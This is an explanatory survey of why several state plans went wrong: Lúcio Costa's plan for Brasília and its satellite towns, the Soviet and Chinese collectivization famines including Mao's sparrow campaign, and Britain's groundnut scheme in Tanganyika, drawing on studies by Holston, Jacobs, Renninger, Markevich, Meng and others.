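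The jurors also listed four criticisms. Three concerned the airport, the empty land beside the lake and the lack of housing on the far shore and peninsulas. The fourth was that Costa had not specified the regional roads, especially those to possible satellite towns. Elsewhere they counted the city's limited size as an advantage and expected the city to spread to the peninsulas and to satellite towns after twenty years.

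The judges noticed one of the most important omissions in the plan and thought it could wait until the late 1970s. But the government founded the first official satellite town, Taguatinga, in 1958, the year after the competition and two years before the capital opened.

### A city without corners

In *The Modernist City* (1989), the anthropologist James Holston traces Costa's design to CIAM, an international association of modern architects whose leading figure was Le Corbusier. CIAM divided city life into housing, work, recreation and traffic, and later added a public core. Its planners wanted to give each function a separate part of the city and to abolish the ordinary street lined with buildings, which they considered unhealthy and unfit for cars.

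Holston interviewed people who had moved to Brasília from other Brazilian towns. They complained that the city had no people in the streets, and most often blamed the lack of street corners. One of them, an engineer at Novacap, had grown up in the northeast and studied in Fortaleza. There he went to a corner bar whenever he wanted to meet a friend or hear the news. In Brasília he practically had to visit the friend at home. People are more reluctant to invite someone home than to meet them in a bar, he said, so he saw fewer people.

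Costa had wanted the shops to face the trees and lawns of the superblocks, with a service road behind them for deliveries and parking. The first residents, both shopkeepers and customers, preferred the side with the traffic, so shopkeepers made the back of their shops the front. Many of the intended entrances ended up behind storage crates and locked gates. Officials disliked the result. When they built the northern half of the city, they split the shops into separate pavilions and set them about 25 feet back from the kerb, up a flight of steps, which made it harder for a street to form.

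Costa knew what made a shopping street enjoyable and wanted Brasília to have one. In his tenth point, he proposed connecting the theatres and cinemas with lanes like the Rua do Ouvidor, a shopping street in Rio, and adding little courtyards with bars and cafés. Holston therefore isn't quite right that the Portuguese word for street, *rua*, appears nowhere in the plan. But Costa put these lanes in the entertainment centre, where the two axes cross, and not outside people's homes.

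Costa had imagined the crossing of Brasília's two main axes as a refined and cosmopolitan place. When he visited its bus station one evening in 1987, he found that workers from the satellite towns had brought it to life instead. They were drinking and talking, in no hurry to catch the bus home. He said he was proud of it, and that they were right and he had been wrong.

### Looking orderly and working well

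The best-known argument against this kind of planning came from the American journalist Jane Jacobs in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961). Jacobs thought planners confused the way a district looks with the way it works. On a street of bars, workshops and flats, shopkeepers keep an eye on the pavement, office workers fill the cafés at lunchtime and residents fill them in the evening. The same street may look like a mess from above, and a map of land uses shows none of this activity. She also wrote that a city cannot be a work of art, which is what the jury had called Costa's plan.

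Jacobs held that a lively district needs four things:

- at least two main uses, such as homes and offices, so that people are outdoors at different times of day;
- short blocks, so that people can take many different routes and pass more shops;
- buildings of different ages, because new or marginal businesses need the low rents of old ones;
- a dense enough population to keep all this going.

The first two conditions are interactions, as this reference uses the term. Offices alone give a café one busy hour, and homes alone may give it another, but the café may need both to survive. The third is a slow variable. A new city has no old buildings when it opens, so even a very long plan for Brasília could not have met that condition. At best, Costa could have left room for cheap buildings and later changes.

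Jacobs learned much of this by watching the street outside her home in New York. Researchers can now check some of it with location data from mobile devices. Renninger (2026), in *Planning for isolation?*, analysed a month of such data from Brasília, covering 331,934 people and 27.4 million stays. He measured whether people of different incomes went to each place, not how lively it was. That is a narrower question, but it bears on Jacobs's first condition.

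Renninger divided people into five income groups of equal size and scored each place from 0 to 1. A place scores 0 if a fifth of its visitors come from each group, and 1 if they all come from the same group. To get the score, he added up the differences between each group's actual share and one fifth, then multiplied the total by five eighths. For example, if the groups make up 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 percent of a café's visitors, the differences add up to 0.6 and the café scores 0.375.

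| Type of area | Median segregation score |
|---|---|
| Civic cores, with many shops and services | 0.333 |
| Mid-rise areas with mixed uses | 0.405 |
| Costa's superblocks | 0.457 |
| Wealthy lakefront suburbs | 0.545 |
| Dense, poor areas with irregular streets | 0.580 |

The areas with mixed uses do best, as Jacobs might have hoped, but they are rare. Civic cores make up 0.7 percent of the small cells into which Renninger divided the city, and mid-rise mixed areas make up 3.6 percent. Within neighbourhoods, the places that front onto a road are relatively mixed, but segregation rises sharply one cell further in, which fits the residents' complaint about corners.

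The results don't support Jacobs's fourth condition, density. Places where buildings cover more of the ground tend to be more segregated, as do green and open places. However, covered ground is only a rough proxy for the number of people, and Jacobs never claimed that density would work without her other conditions. Together, 121 features of the buildings, streets, amenities and surroundings explain about 36 percent of the variation in the scores, while the number of visitors alone explains only 15 percent. These are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if the government opened a row of cafés in a superblock.

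Still, part of what Jacobs knew from her window can now go into a table, and a planner could put a segregation score next to the number of dwellings. The scale of the table matters a great deal. Renninger's average score is 0.282 for whole districts but 0.545 for single blocks, so Brasília looks about half as segregated to an official who has only the district figures. (Merging places with different visitors will usually lower the score, so some of this gap would appear in any city.)

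The superblocks are less segregated than the poor districts, which their critics might not expect, and 22.9 percent of all encounters between the richest and poorest groups happen there. This is partly because poorer people travel there to work. On weekends, when fewer people commute, the civic cores and superblocks become more segregated.

### Where the builders lived

In his seventeenth point, Costa wrote that Novacap must prevent shanty towns and provide decent, affordable homes for the entire population within the plan. He expected some superblocks to cost more than others, but he hoped grouping them in fours would bring different classes together. According to Holston, the original idea was that ministers and their chauffeurs would live in the same superblock.

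In practice, the core had too little housing for the workers and migrants whom the construction attracted, so labour camps and informal settlements grew up beside it from the start. Holston's opening chapter, *Premises and Paradoxes*, explains that migrants came mainly for jobs, higher wages and quick advancement. The government cleared many of their settlements and moved the residents to satellite towns. It founded the largest such scheme, Ceilândia, in 1971, with about 17,000 plots. The first three letters of its name stand for the Campaign to Eradicate Invasions; "invasions" was the official word for informal settlements.

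Scott reports that by 1980, the planned city had less than half the people its planners expected, while 75 percent of Brasília's population lived in other settlements. His claim that nobody had anticipated these settlements is too strong, given the jury's remarks about satellite towns. *The Pilot Plan and the regional plans for Brasília* also describes how scientific commissions had discussed regional planning since the late 1940s, and how Novacap planned the distribution of schools, health care and other services across the federal district. But little of this was in the winning entry.

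The imbalance has lasted. By about 2000 the city had 1.5 million people, so two thirds of them would have lived outside the core even if it had held its full 500,000. Renninger cites a more recent survey that counted about 1.2 million commuters. Even if the core were full and every resident had a job, 58 percent of the commuters would have to live elsewhere. The real share is almost certainly higher, since the core also houses children and retired people.

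### How far from the centre?

In *The costs of Utopia*, the urban planner Bertaud (2017) calculated how far the average resident lives from the centre in 16 cities. Because bigger cities have longer distances, he divided each result by the average distance in a round, evenly populated city with the same built-up area. That average is two thirds of the radius. For example, a round city with 300 square kilometres of built-up land would have a radius of 9.8 kilometres and an average distance of 6.5 kilometres.

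Eleven cities in which the land market mostly determined where people live scored between 0.82 and 1.03. The average resident of Brasília lives more than three times as far from the centre as the average resident of Budapest, although Brasília's built-up area is slightly smaller. That implies a score of about 2.5 or more for Brasília. At that score, the average distance in the 300-square-kilometre example would rise from 6.5 kilometres to at least 16. New York's average distance is only 10 percent shorter than Brasília's, even though New York's built-up area is nearly ten times as large.

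The trouble is that Brasília's density rises with distance from the centre, whereas in most cities it falls. Low density is not the cause, since the city is twice as dense as Berlin. Bertaud says officials often put satellite towns more than 20 kilometres from the core to avoid spoiling its monumental effect. Because the government owned the land, high prices near the centre did not lead anyone to build more homes there.

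Bertaud blames a "cult of design", but his own comparison suggests that Costa's sketches explain only part of Brasília's density pattern. Johannesburg and Moscow have the same pattern without anything like Costa's plan, as a result of apartheid in Johannesburg and Soviet housing policy in Moscow. In all three cities, the government decided where people would live with little regard to the price of land. Bertaud picked his cities by hand and did not run a statistical test, though the gap is so large that a different selection would probably not remove it.

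In the survey that Renninger cites, 41.6 percent of commuters work in the planned core, so most work elsewhere. He also measured how widely each person's movements spread. The median was 4.18 kilometres for the poorest group and 3.98 for the richest, a difference of only 5 percent. (Someone who divided their time equally between two places 8 kilometres apart would score 4.) But the poorest group travels 2.87 times as far as the richest to reach places where the classes mix. The layout burdens a cleaner who lives in a satellite town and works in a ministry much more than it burdens someone who works near home.

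### Would any plan have coped?

Brasília is a success in several ways. It works as the national capital, and in 1987 UNESCO made it the first modern city on the World Heritage List. Residents of the core describe it as green and pleasant, even when they miss the street life of older cities. Many people who could afford to live elsewhere choose the core, and half of the richest fifth in Renninger's data live in superblocks. People in the satellite towns complain of poor services, but they also describe networks of mutual help that strengthened their social life.

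Perhaps the population simply grew too fast. Novacap had asked for a city of at most 500,000 people, and three times as many came. Every competitor, including M. M. M. Roberto, worked to the same limit, so a more detailed plan might have been overwhelmed as well.

Growth explains why the capital needed more homes better than it explains where they were built. If the only problem had been too many people, the core should have filled up first, but in 1980 it was less than half full while three quarters of the population lived outside it. The government also had to house the people who were building the city, and it housed them outside it. Taguatinga existed before the capital opened, so decades of unexpected growth cannot account for it.

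This weakens the idea that Brasília failed for lack of local knowledge. The plan did suffer from neglecting residents' attachment to street corners, which was local knowledge of a sort. But anyone could have seen, without special knowledge of the Brazilian interior, that a large construction project requires a lot of workers and that many of them will stay. The competition rules had even suggested that entrants describe the stages of construction, but Costa drew the finished city. A juror could have asked him how many labourers it would take to build it, where they would sleep in 1958 and whether they could afford a superblock in 1961. He could have fitted a rough answer on one more sheet of paper.

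## Why did collectivized farming in the Soviet Union and China end in famine?

After the Soviet Union and China collectivized farming, planners' mistakes about food contributed to famine in both countries. Under collectivization, the state merged family farms into large collective ones and took control of their grain. Famine killed between 5 and 10.8 million people in the Soviet Union from 1931 to 1933, and between 16.5 and 45 million in China from 1959 to 1961.

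A farm plan can lead to famine in several ways. The planners may know too little about local conditions and expect a larger harvest than the farms can produce. Local officials may send false reports, and the planners then count on grain that doesn't exist. Or the government may know that people will go hungry and take the grain anyway. The claim that plan summaries leave out important information mainly addresses the first of these. A longer plan description would not have helped if the added figures were false, or if the government was willing to let people starve.

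### A plan built on past harvests

The Soviet First Five-Year Plan, published in 1928, set yearly targets for each province up to 1933 for grain production and for procurement, the compulsory delivery of farm produce to the state. According to *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024), planners based the production targets mainly on past harvests, geography and the size of the rural workforce, and assumed rapid growth everywhere. The planners meant procurement to leave villagers with enough food to work.

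The villagers ate whatever remained after the state took its share, so they bore the full effect of any error in the harvest forecast. Suppose planners expected a village to grow 100 tons and decided to take 30, leaving 70. If the village grew only 60 and they still took 30, the villagers would have 30 left. A harvest 40 percent below the forecast would leave them with 57 percent less food than planned.

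Soviet leaders also set targets for how much land farms should sow, and they wanted very large farms with tractors that Moscow would allocate. Verblud, the wheat farm that Wilson and Ware helped to plan, was an extreme case. According to Scott, officials in one western district drew the new collective farms as squares on a map, ignoring villages, rivers, hills and swamps.

Planners based their calculations on past harvests from family farms. These families had their own horses and seed, rotated crops to suit their soil, and kept or sold much of what they grew. Planners took these conditions for granted, although collectivization was about to change most of them.

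The Bolsheviks had an earlier warning about farmers' willingness to work. During the Civil War of 1918 to 1922, they seized what they considered surplus grain, and peasants responded by sowing less. By 1921 the sown area was about 35 percent smaller than in 1916. The famine that began in 1921 killed about five million people, and Lenin brought back a market in farm produce. The Bolsheviks concluded from this experience that they needed more control over farming.

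### From lost horses to lost harvests

Forced collectivization began in late 1929, and by the summer of 1932 more than 60 percent of rural households lived on collective farms. The government exiled about two million people as kulaks, its term for supposedly rich peasants, who were often the more productive farmers. Other peasants slaughtered and ate their animals when they lost ownership of them, or neglected those that now belonged to the collective. Between 1929 and 1932 the number of horses fell by 42 percent and cattle by 40 percent.

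Most farms still relied on horses for ploughing and on manure to fertilize the soil, so fewer animals meant smaller harvests. Families had also traditionally relied on eating their animals when the harvest was bad. A plan with separate targets for livestock and grain would not show that losing animals both shrank the harvest and removed this reserve of food. Pressure to sow more grain also led farms to leave less land fallow and disrupt their crop rotations.

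The 1931 harvest was poor. News of starvation reached Moscow, but the government did not lower procurement, and hungry villagers ate grain that they needed for seed. That helped make the next harvest even smaller. In Ukraine the collapse was very fast:

| Harvest | Grain produced (million tons) | Grain procured (million tons) | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
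| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

The official harvest figures were too high because the government used them to advertise the success of its policies. To correct them, Markevich and colleagues used a secret assessment by Gosplan, the state planning agency, that gave the share of the harvest that the state collected. They estimated the harvest by dividing the officials' count of collected grain by that share.

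Stalin reduced the procurement targets in 1932, but the state still took nearly half of a very small harvest. Rural Ukrainians had about 0.5 kilograms of grain per person per day, below their estimated needs of 0.778. If the state had taken nothing from them, they would have had 1.01 kilograms. Even if the harvest had also fed Ukraine's cities, there would have been 0.79 kilograms per person. The other Soviet republics had about 1 kilogram per person without any Ukrainian grain.

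The 0.79 kilograms available in Ukraine was barely above the standard of 0.778, and losses of around 5 percent in storage and transport would have reduced it to 0.75. But the standard allows for hard physical work, and people can survive on less. The fall in the harvest was therefore severe, but it did not make mass starvation unavoidable.

### Kazakh herders

Between 1 and 1.5 million people died in Kazakhstan, most of them ethnic Kazakhs. Many Kazakhs were herders who moved their sheep, horses and other animals between seasonal pastures on the dry steppe, because no single pasture could feed a large herd all year. The routes mattered to the herders as much as the land itself, since the animals needed them to reach grass and water as the seasons changed.

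Soviet officials regarded the Kazakh herders' nomadic life as backward. They pressed the herders to settle on collective farms and demanded deliveries of meat and grain. Animals that stayed in one place ran short of fodder, and families slaughtered other animals or gave them up to meet the state's demands. Within a few years Kazakhstan lost about nine tenths of its livestock, on which the herders depended for food, transport and savings.

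The forced settlement of Kazakh herders is the clearest ecological case in either famine. An official could have counted every animal and mapped every pasture and still missed how herders moved the animals between pastures. Some Soviet specialists had argued in the 1920s that mobile herding made better use of the dry steppe than settled farming could. But the state's demands for meat and grain would have hurt the herders even if it had let them keep moving. Kazakhstan has no reliable mortality data for these years, so it is very hard to separate deaths caused by settlement from deaths caused by the deliveries.

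### Weather, collectivization or ethnicity?

The data are better for Ukraine, where estimates of the death toll run from 2.6 to 3.9 million. In *The Political Economy of Famine*, Naumenko (2021) estimates that collectivization explains up to 52 percent of the excess deaths and weather at most 8.1 percent. Some historians argue that bad weather cut the harvest and that Ukraine suffered most because it was a major grain region, but Naumenko found that the weather of 1931 and 1932 should have produced harvests close to the average for 1924 to 1929.

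The figure for collectivization comes from comparing districts within Ukraine. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* explains that among districts with a similar climate, past productivity and 1932 weather, those with more collective farms had more deaths on average in 1933. That could be because collective farms grew less grain or because officials found it easier to take grain from them. The study has no district data on production or procurement, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot distinguish famine deaths from ordinary ones, a weakness that Naumenko and her co-authors acknowledge in their later paper.

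Scott thinks collective farms failed at production but served the state well as a means of taking grain and keeping control. In the 1920s Soviet officials faced some 25 million household farms and often did not know how much land a family had or what it grew. Collectivization replaced these with about a quarter of a million farms whose managers answered to the state. In this respect legibility worked as intended, since officials could find the grain and villagers had fewer places to hide it.

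Officials took grain unequally. Markevich and colleagues compared deaths in 1933 with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in the 1926 census across 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. They allowed for differences in grain production and in the share of people living in cities. Their results imply that the famine killed 51 more people per 1,000 in a province where everyone was Ukrainian than in one with no Ukrainians. In ordinary years, the average death rate from all causes was 21 per 1,000.

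The size of a province's harvest, however, did not help predict its famine deaths, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Ukrainians died mainly because their harvest failed. The link between deaths and the Ukrainian share of the population also appears outside Ukraine and among districts within the same province, but not in the Russian famine of 1892. These findings make it less likely that something about Ukrainian land or customs made people there more vulnerable to famine.

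Markevich and colleagues calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people, famine deaths would have been 92 percent lower in Ukraine and 77 percent lower across the three republics. Grain procurement accounts for about half of the difference between Ukrainian and other death rates. For the same harvest, the state took a share 18 percentage points larger from an entirely Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. Limits on migration and demands for other foods may account for some of the rest.

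These percentages are less exact than they look. The data record deaths by region rather than by ethnicity, and the model accounts for only 2.26 million famine deaths across all three republics, fewer than most estimates for Ukraine alone. Readers also can't add the 92 percent to Naumenko's 52 percent for collectivization, because a heavily collectivized Ukrainian district would count towards both.

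Bias against Ukrainians in grain procurement does not prove that Stalin planned a famine in advance, and historians have found no direct order for one. The 1928 plan was already biased, since an entirely Ukrainian province was to keep 0.275 kilograms less grain per person per day than a province with the same production target and no Ukrainians. But if farms had met the plan's high production targets, people would still have had enough to eat. There is much stronger evidence that the government kept taking grain from Ukrainians after the harvest fell.

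### Why China's best farmland suffered most

China modelled its procurement system on the Soviet one. In 1958 it began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize quickly and reorganize farming into communes. As in the Soviet Union, families slaughtered draught animals as collectivization spread. Grain output per person fell by about 15 percent in 1959, and famine became widespread when villages ran out of grain early the next year.

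*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) argues that the shortage alone does not explain the famine. It estimates that after the state procured grain in 1959, rural people still had enough for an average of 2,329 calories a day, and that the population needed 804 calories per person to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development. The food must therefore have been very unequally distributed. The paper also finds that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person.

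One explanation is that the government set delivery targets before it knew the size of the harvest. It often needed more than a year to verify what a region had grown, so it based the targets on harvests from at least two years earlier. A committee of about seven people made almost all procurement decisions. The government also took a larger share from productive regions, because it aimed to collect everything beyond what villagers needed for food and seed.

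This example comes from their paper. A country has two farming regions, A and B, and a city, and each of the three needs 100 tons of food a year to avoid starvation. One year in five is bad, and both regions then grow 20 percent less than usual. The government cannot find out in time whether a year is bad, so it plans for the average harvest, which is 240 tons in A and 163 in B. To feed everyone equally, it plans to give each place 134 tons, so every year it collects 106 tons from A and 29 from B and sends them to the city.

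| | Normal harvest | Bad harvest | Delivery | Food in a normal year | Food in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | receives 134 | 134 | 134 |

(The figures are in tons, with small rounding errors.)

In a bad year people in A starve, although they grow the most food. A loses 50 tons of its harvest and B loses only 34, but both must still deliver the full amount. The country still has 336 tons, enough for A, B and the city to get 112 each. If the government had known the true harvests in time, it could even have kept sending 134 tons to the city and left A and B with about 101 tons each, enough to prevent starvation.

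The government in this example wants to feed everyone but fails because it is far from the facts it needs. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought central planning had this problem in general, because knowledge of local circumstances is spread among many people.

The government could not rely on local leaders to report the harvest accurately, because they had reasons to lie. Some reported too little so they could keep grain for their villages or themselves. Others reported too much because they wanted promotion or felt pressure to meet a target. If deliveries are fixed, a leader gains less by lying about this year's harvest, but the government also ignores true reports of a disaster.

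Exaggerated reports can still do harm if they affect later targets. Suppose they lead the government in the example to raise its forecast for region A by 10 percent. It would then demand about 122 tons from A, leaving only 78 tons there in a bad year. People in A would not starve in a normal year, so the mistake could go unnoticed until the harvest failed.

To test whether inflexible grain procurement contributed to China's famine, Meng and colleagues estimated how much grain the government would have expected from each province between 1954 and 1964. They based each estimate on the harvest two years earlier plus recent growth, then compared it with the actual harvest. Death rates rose when the harvest fell short, and generally rose more when the gap was larger. They estimate that inflexible procurement explains 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths.

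The differences in the gap between provinces mattered. The average gap during the famine was 14.9 kilograms per person, and the model predicts almost no famine deaths if every province had faced exactly that gap. But the government's expectations in this test are reconstructed, not taken from the original plans, and more than half of the deaths remain unexplained. By one estimate cited in the paper, politically radical provincial leaders raised procurement enough to account for about 16 percent of the deaths.

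China's leaders could also have learned more than they did. After a political purge in 1957, they sent many able officials away for re-education in 1958, including statisticians who could have estimated the 1959 harvest. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned other leaders of a possible famine, but they went ahead with high procurement that autumn.

### The war on sparrows

The sparrow campaign shows more directly what can happen when planners leave out an interaction. In 1955, while Mao Zedong was drafting a long-term plan for agriculture, farmers told him that sparrows ate their grain. He put sparrows on a list of four pests to eliminate nationwide, along with flies, mosquitoes and rats. The reasoning was not irrational on its face, as the economics site VoxDev points out. Sparrows do eat grain, especially in winter, but they also eat insects that damage crops. In spring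 and summer, insects can make up 70 to 80 percent of young sparrows' diet.

Scientists warned Mao before the campaign began that killing sparrows could lead to outbreaks of insects. The biologist Zhu Xi cited Frederick the Great of Prussia, who tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered such outbreaks and had to import new birds. Zhu asked for more research, but Mao went ahead. People destroyed nests, shot birds with slingshots and banged pots so that sparrows would die of exhaustion, killing about two billion in 1958 and 1959.

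The effect of this on harvests is hard to measure because nobody counted China's sparrows before the campaign or kept systematic records of insect outbreaks after it. In *Campaigning for Extinction*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) used modern bird sightings and data on soil, altitude and climate to estimate how well each county suited sparrows. They then compared crop output before and after 1958 in 610 rural counties. If killing sparrows harmed crops, output should have fallen most where sparrows had been most numerous.

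Counties one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows had rice harvests 5.3 percent smaller and wheat harvests 8.7 percent smaller during the campaign to kill sparrows. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, increased in the same counties after the government allowed families to plant them in 1960. The campaign explains an estimated 19.6 percent of the fall in national crop yields during the famine.

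The government expected harvests to improve once the sparrows were gone, so it also raised delivery quotas in the counties that suited sparrows best. These counties had to deliver more grain from smaller harvests. Frank and colleagues estimate that the death rate there was 9.6 percent higher as a result, and that the campaign caused nearly two million deaths nationally. That would be 4 to 12 percent of all famine deaths, depending on which estimate of the total is right.

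The counties that suited sparrows might have differed in some other way that mattered only after 1958. The results held, however, after accounting for how well each county suited rice and wheat, and for steel production, livestock and other features of the Great Leap Forward. The estimates for single years are imprecise, and the evidence is stronger for the campaign period as a whole.

The sparrow case does not fit the usual contrast between ignorant planners and knowledgeable locals. Farmers made the complaint that led to the campaign, while scientists at the national academy knew that sparrows ate insects. The missing knowledge was about an interaction, as the omission claim predicts, but it was not especially local, and it had reached Mao before he made his decision.

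### What leaders did when they heard

Each of the four studies bears on the three possible causes, but none measures how many deaths came from false reports alone.

| Study | Ignorance of local conditions | False reports | Deliberate extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naumenko | Some support: deaths rose with collectivization, perhaps through smaller harvests | No test | Some support: signs of discrimination against Ukrainians and Germans |
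| Markevich and colleagues | Little support: harvest size did not predict deaths | Official harvest figures were too high, but there is no estimate of the effect on deaths | Strong support: the state took more from Ukrainians for the same harvest |
| Meng and colleagues | Strong support, if it includes ignorance of the current harvest | Compatible with the model, which does not measure it separately | Some support: the system aimed to take everything above basic needs |
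| Frank and colleagues | Strong support for harm from a missed interaction, though Mao had heard of it | Some support: official provincial figures show a smaller fall in output than later county records | Little support: quotas rose because officials expected more grain |

How governments responded when they learned that people were starving also helps distinguish ignorance from extraction as a cause of the famines. A government that had taken too much grain by mistake should, after learning this, take less and send some back.

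The Soviet government reduced its demands for grain in 1932 but used force to collect the lower amount. In December the Politburo, the Party's top committee, accused Ukrainian nationalists of sabotaging procurement and ordered regional officials to crush resistance. In January 1933, shortly before deaths peaked, Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving. Ukraine had received 176,200 tons of aid in 1932, or about 15 grams per person per day. Ignorance may help explain the poor harvests of 1931 and 1932, but it cannot explain why the government prevented starving people from leaving.

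China's leaders did change course, but too late. Death rates peaked in the spring of 1960, and the government began a systematic response that summer. It sent workers back to the villages and let families grow food for themselves. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, used up 30 million tons of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported. Mao had already dropped sparrows from the list of pests in March 1960, four months after the Academy of Sciences sent him a detailed report on their diet.

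The two governments also had different political reasons to act. Ukrainian peasants had resisted collectivization especially strongly, and Stalin feared losing Ukraine. The Chinese famine struck the countryside where the Communist Party had its main support, including the home provinces of its top leaders. In 1957 Mao had warned party members not to repeat Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain from the peasants. Two years later, when local leaders reported low harvests, he was unwilling to believe them.

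## What did the plans for groundnuts and new villages in Tanzania leave out?

Mao went ahead with killing sparrows after scientists had warned him about insects. Britain's groundnut scheme in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, was a much smaller disaster, but its approval papers survive, so we can more easily trace who knew of a danger and whom the warning reached. Twenty years after the British left the groundnut fields, independent Tanzania began forcing millions of its people into planned villages. The question there is instead why a government that had promised to use persuasion turned to force.

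### Nine weeks, mostly in the air

Frank Samuel, managing director of the United Africa Company, thought of the groundnut scheme while flying over Tanganyika in early 1946. His company was looking for new sources of edible oil for its parent, Unilever, which made three quarters of Western Europe's margarine. As Esselborn points out, it was still the rainy season, so the bush probably looked green and fertile. Samuel proposed clearing 2.5 million acres for about £8 million.

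The government then sent the three-man mission whose report won over John Strachey. Its leader, Wakefield, was an agronomist who had run Tanganyika's agriculture department. The other two members were an official from the Colonial Office and the head of the plantation department at Samuel's company. In nine weeks they covered 10,000 miles by air and 3,000 by road and rail. Rizzo (2006) writes in *What Was Left of the Groundnut Scheme?* that they spent most of the time flying over the bush. Their plan was bigger than Samuel's and cost three times as much.

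The mission forecast harvests of 56,920 tons from 150,000 acres in 1948 and 227,676 tons from 600,000 acres in 1949. Both forecasts work out at 850 pounds of shelled nuts per acre because the mission multiplied one average by the acreage, much as German foresters did with their standard trees. It did not add up local estimates, as the exact totals might suggest. It used the same average even for the first crop on newly cleared bush.

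The survey mission had examined very little soil. It divided the land into light sandy soils and red loams. When it chose Kongwa, in the dry centre of the country, it seems to have relied mainly on what it saw from the air and on one fortieth of an acre (a square with sides of 33 feet) that it dug up in an African farmer's groundnut field. The area to be developed there was about twenty million times as large.

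The only local rainfall records for Kongwa came from a church mission and covered seven years. Records for the surrounding province showed erratic rains and a drought about one year in seven. If each year's weather is independent of the last, a new farm there has a 37 percent chance of at least one drought in its first three years.

The mission estimated that clearing would cost £3 17s. 4d. an acre and suggested hiring firms that already had the necessary machinery. But according to an account of the scheme from San José State University, nobody knew how to do the job and the right equipment did not yet exist.

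### What ministers promised and what they got

Ministers published their decision in a White Paper in February 1947. According to *Government Adoption of the Scheme*, a later official account, they called the scheme "agriculturally sound" and thought it involved no unjustifiable financial risk. They also acknowledged "considerable risks" and promised to revise the plan as they learned more. Their figures were more cautious than the mission's. They assumed a yield of 750 pounds an acre and a production cost of £17 18s. a ton, compared with the mission's £14 5s. 6d. Groundnuts were selling for about £40 a ton, so the plan seemed to leave plenty of room for error.

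We can estimate how far yields could fall before the scheme lost money. Producing 750 pounds an acre at £17 18s. a ton means spending about £6 an acre. If costs depend mainly on acreage, a farm that spent this much and sold its nuts at £40 a ton would break even at about 336 pounds an acre. In July 1949 the government reported that the crop harvested so far had averaged 245 pounds an acre (Hansard, 1949). At that yield the scheme would have lost money even if machinery and clearing had cost what ministers expected.

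| | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First year's clearing | 150,000 acres | 13,746 acres flattened, 7,500 acres under crop |
| Total clearing | 3.21 million acres | Less than 7 percent of that |
| Groundnuts per acre | 850 lb (mission), 750 lb (ministers) | 245 lb in the 1949 harvest |
| Capital | £24 million, repaid within a few years | About £36 million written off in 1951 |

The operators bought more groundnuts for seed than they harvested. The government wrote off £35,871,125 in 1951 and later cancelled another £4.2 million, according to Hansard (1956). These sums include a smaller venture in Queensland, but they still imply a loss of roughly £160 or more for every acre cleared. The plan had allowed about £7 10s. an acre.

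Most of the tractors were second-hand, and at times three quarters of those that reached the fields were out of action. At Kongwa the red soil set like concrete in the dry season. It wore out a ploughshare in five hours and held the nuts so tightly that machines could not dig them out. In March 1949, the critical month for growth, Kongwa's fields had about an inch of rain or less. The same drought affected much of the continent, from Kenya to South Africa.

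Officials in London watched the acreage figure, and the people reporting it found ways to raise it. Employees complained about "political sunflower", a crop planted mainly to increase the number of acres sown, which yielded 99 pounds an acre in 1949. The land reported as "cleared" also included open grassland that needed only ploughing. In the second year the scheme reported nearly 50,000 acres, but perhaps 13,000 of these were former bush where workers had properly cleared the land and removed the roots.

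### Who knew, and who told the ministers?

Esselborn's history shows that people had identified most of the groundnut scheme's main dangers before the Cabinet decided. When the government later wrote off the money, the new Minister of Food, Maurice Webb, told Parliament that nobody had comparable experience and that only trying could show what was possible. He also said that experienced people had backed the scheme, and he was right that Britons, who were living on seven ounces of fat a week in 1947, had good reasons to want more (Hansard, *Overseas Resources Development Bill*).

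Drought at Kongwa is the clearest example. Local people called the area the country of perpetual drought. A missionary had tried to farm there in 1878 and given up for lack of water. The governor of Tanganyika advised against the site, and the best weather data showed that it was among the driest places in the territory and had too little rain for groundnuts. All the evidence indicated that the area was too dry, though it was imprecise. With only seven years of records, nobody knew exactly how much rain fell, as one member of Parliament argued in Hansard (1950).

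The managers had a reason to start at Kongwa anyway, since they could connect it to an existing railway with sixteen miles of track, whereas the wetter south needed a port and a railway first. At the third site, Urambo, the colonial government had asked them to wait because a mine's new railway would take all the available labour. Agricultural experts also feared that growing so many groundnuts together there would spread rosette, a virus. The disease became so common at Urambo that officials banned the crop for several years from 1953. Kongwa escaped it, probably because the air was drier, so averaging the two sites would hide their opposite problems.

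Experts had also doubted the plan's large, uniform fields. In 1946 Colonial Office agronomists responded to Wakefield's report that it would be almost impossible to find very large blocks of East African land with such even soil and slopes. A team the scheme sent to North America found that even there, groundnut farmers often preferred mules to tractors and kept their fields small.

It is harder to judge whether officials could have foreseen the problem of hard soil. They said they could not have, and no written warning seems to have described the problem as specifically as the worn-out ploughshares later showed it. But African farmers around Kongwa worked their land only in the rainy season, when the ground was soft. Europeans attributed this to laziness until the scheme had to adopt the same timetable. Local practice was not always the better guide, though. In the dry season of 1947–48,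 most African maize around Kongwa failed, while the scheme's scientists succeeded with selected varieties on small plots.

How much of this reached ministers is less certain. The objection about uniform land reached Whitehall before the decision, and Wakefield had to defend his report against criticism from government departments. But the Ministry of Food, which was in charge, had deliberately bypassed the Colonial Office and the government in Tanganyika because it considered them too slow. One of the ministry's senior officials thought it should help overcome "inertia or scepticism" elsewhere, according to *‘The Poison of the Official Pen…’*. An official with that attitude would see a warning about rain as another delay. Cabinet ministers may have known only that there were "considerable risks", not where the risks lay or how likely they were.

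The mission recommended rotating crops and the White Paper described the rotation (Hansard, 1948), although many accounts call the scheme a monoculture. As with Wilson's wheat farm, the planners considered how one crop affects the next but neglected how their machines would work on the local soil.

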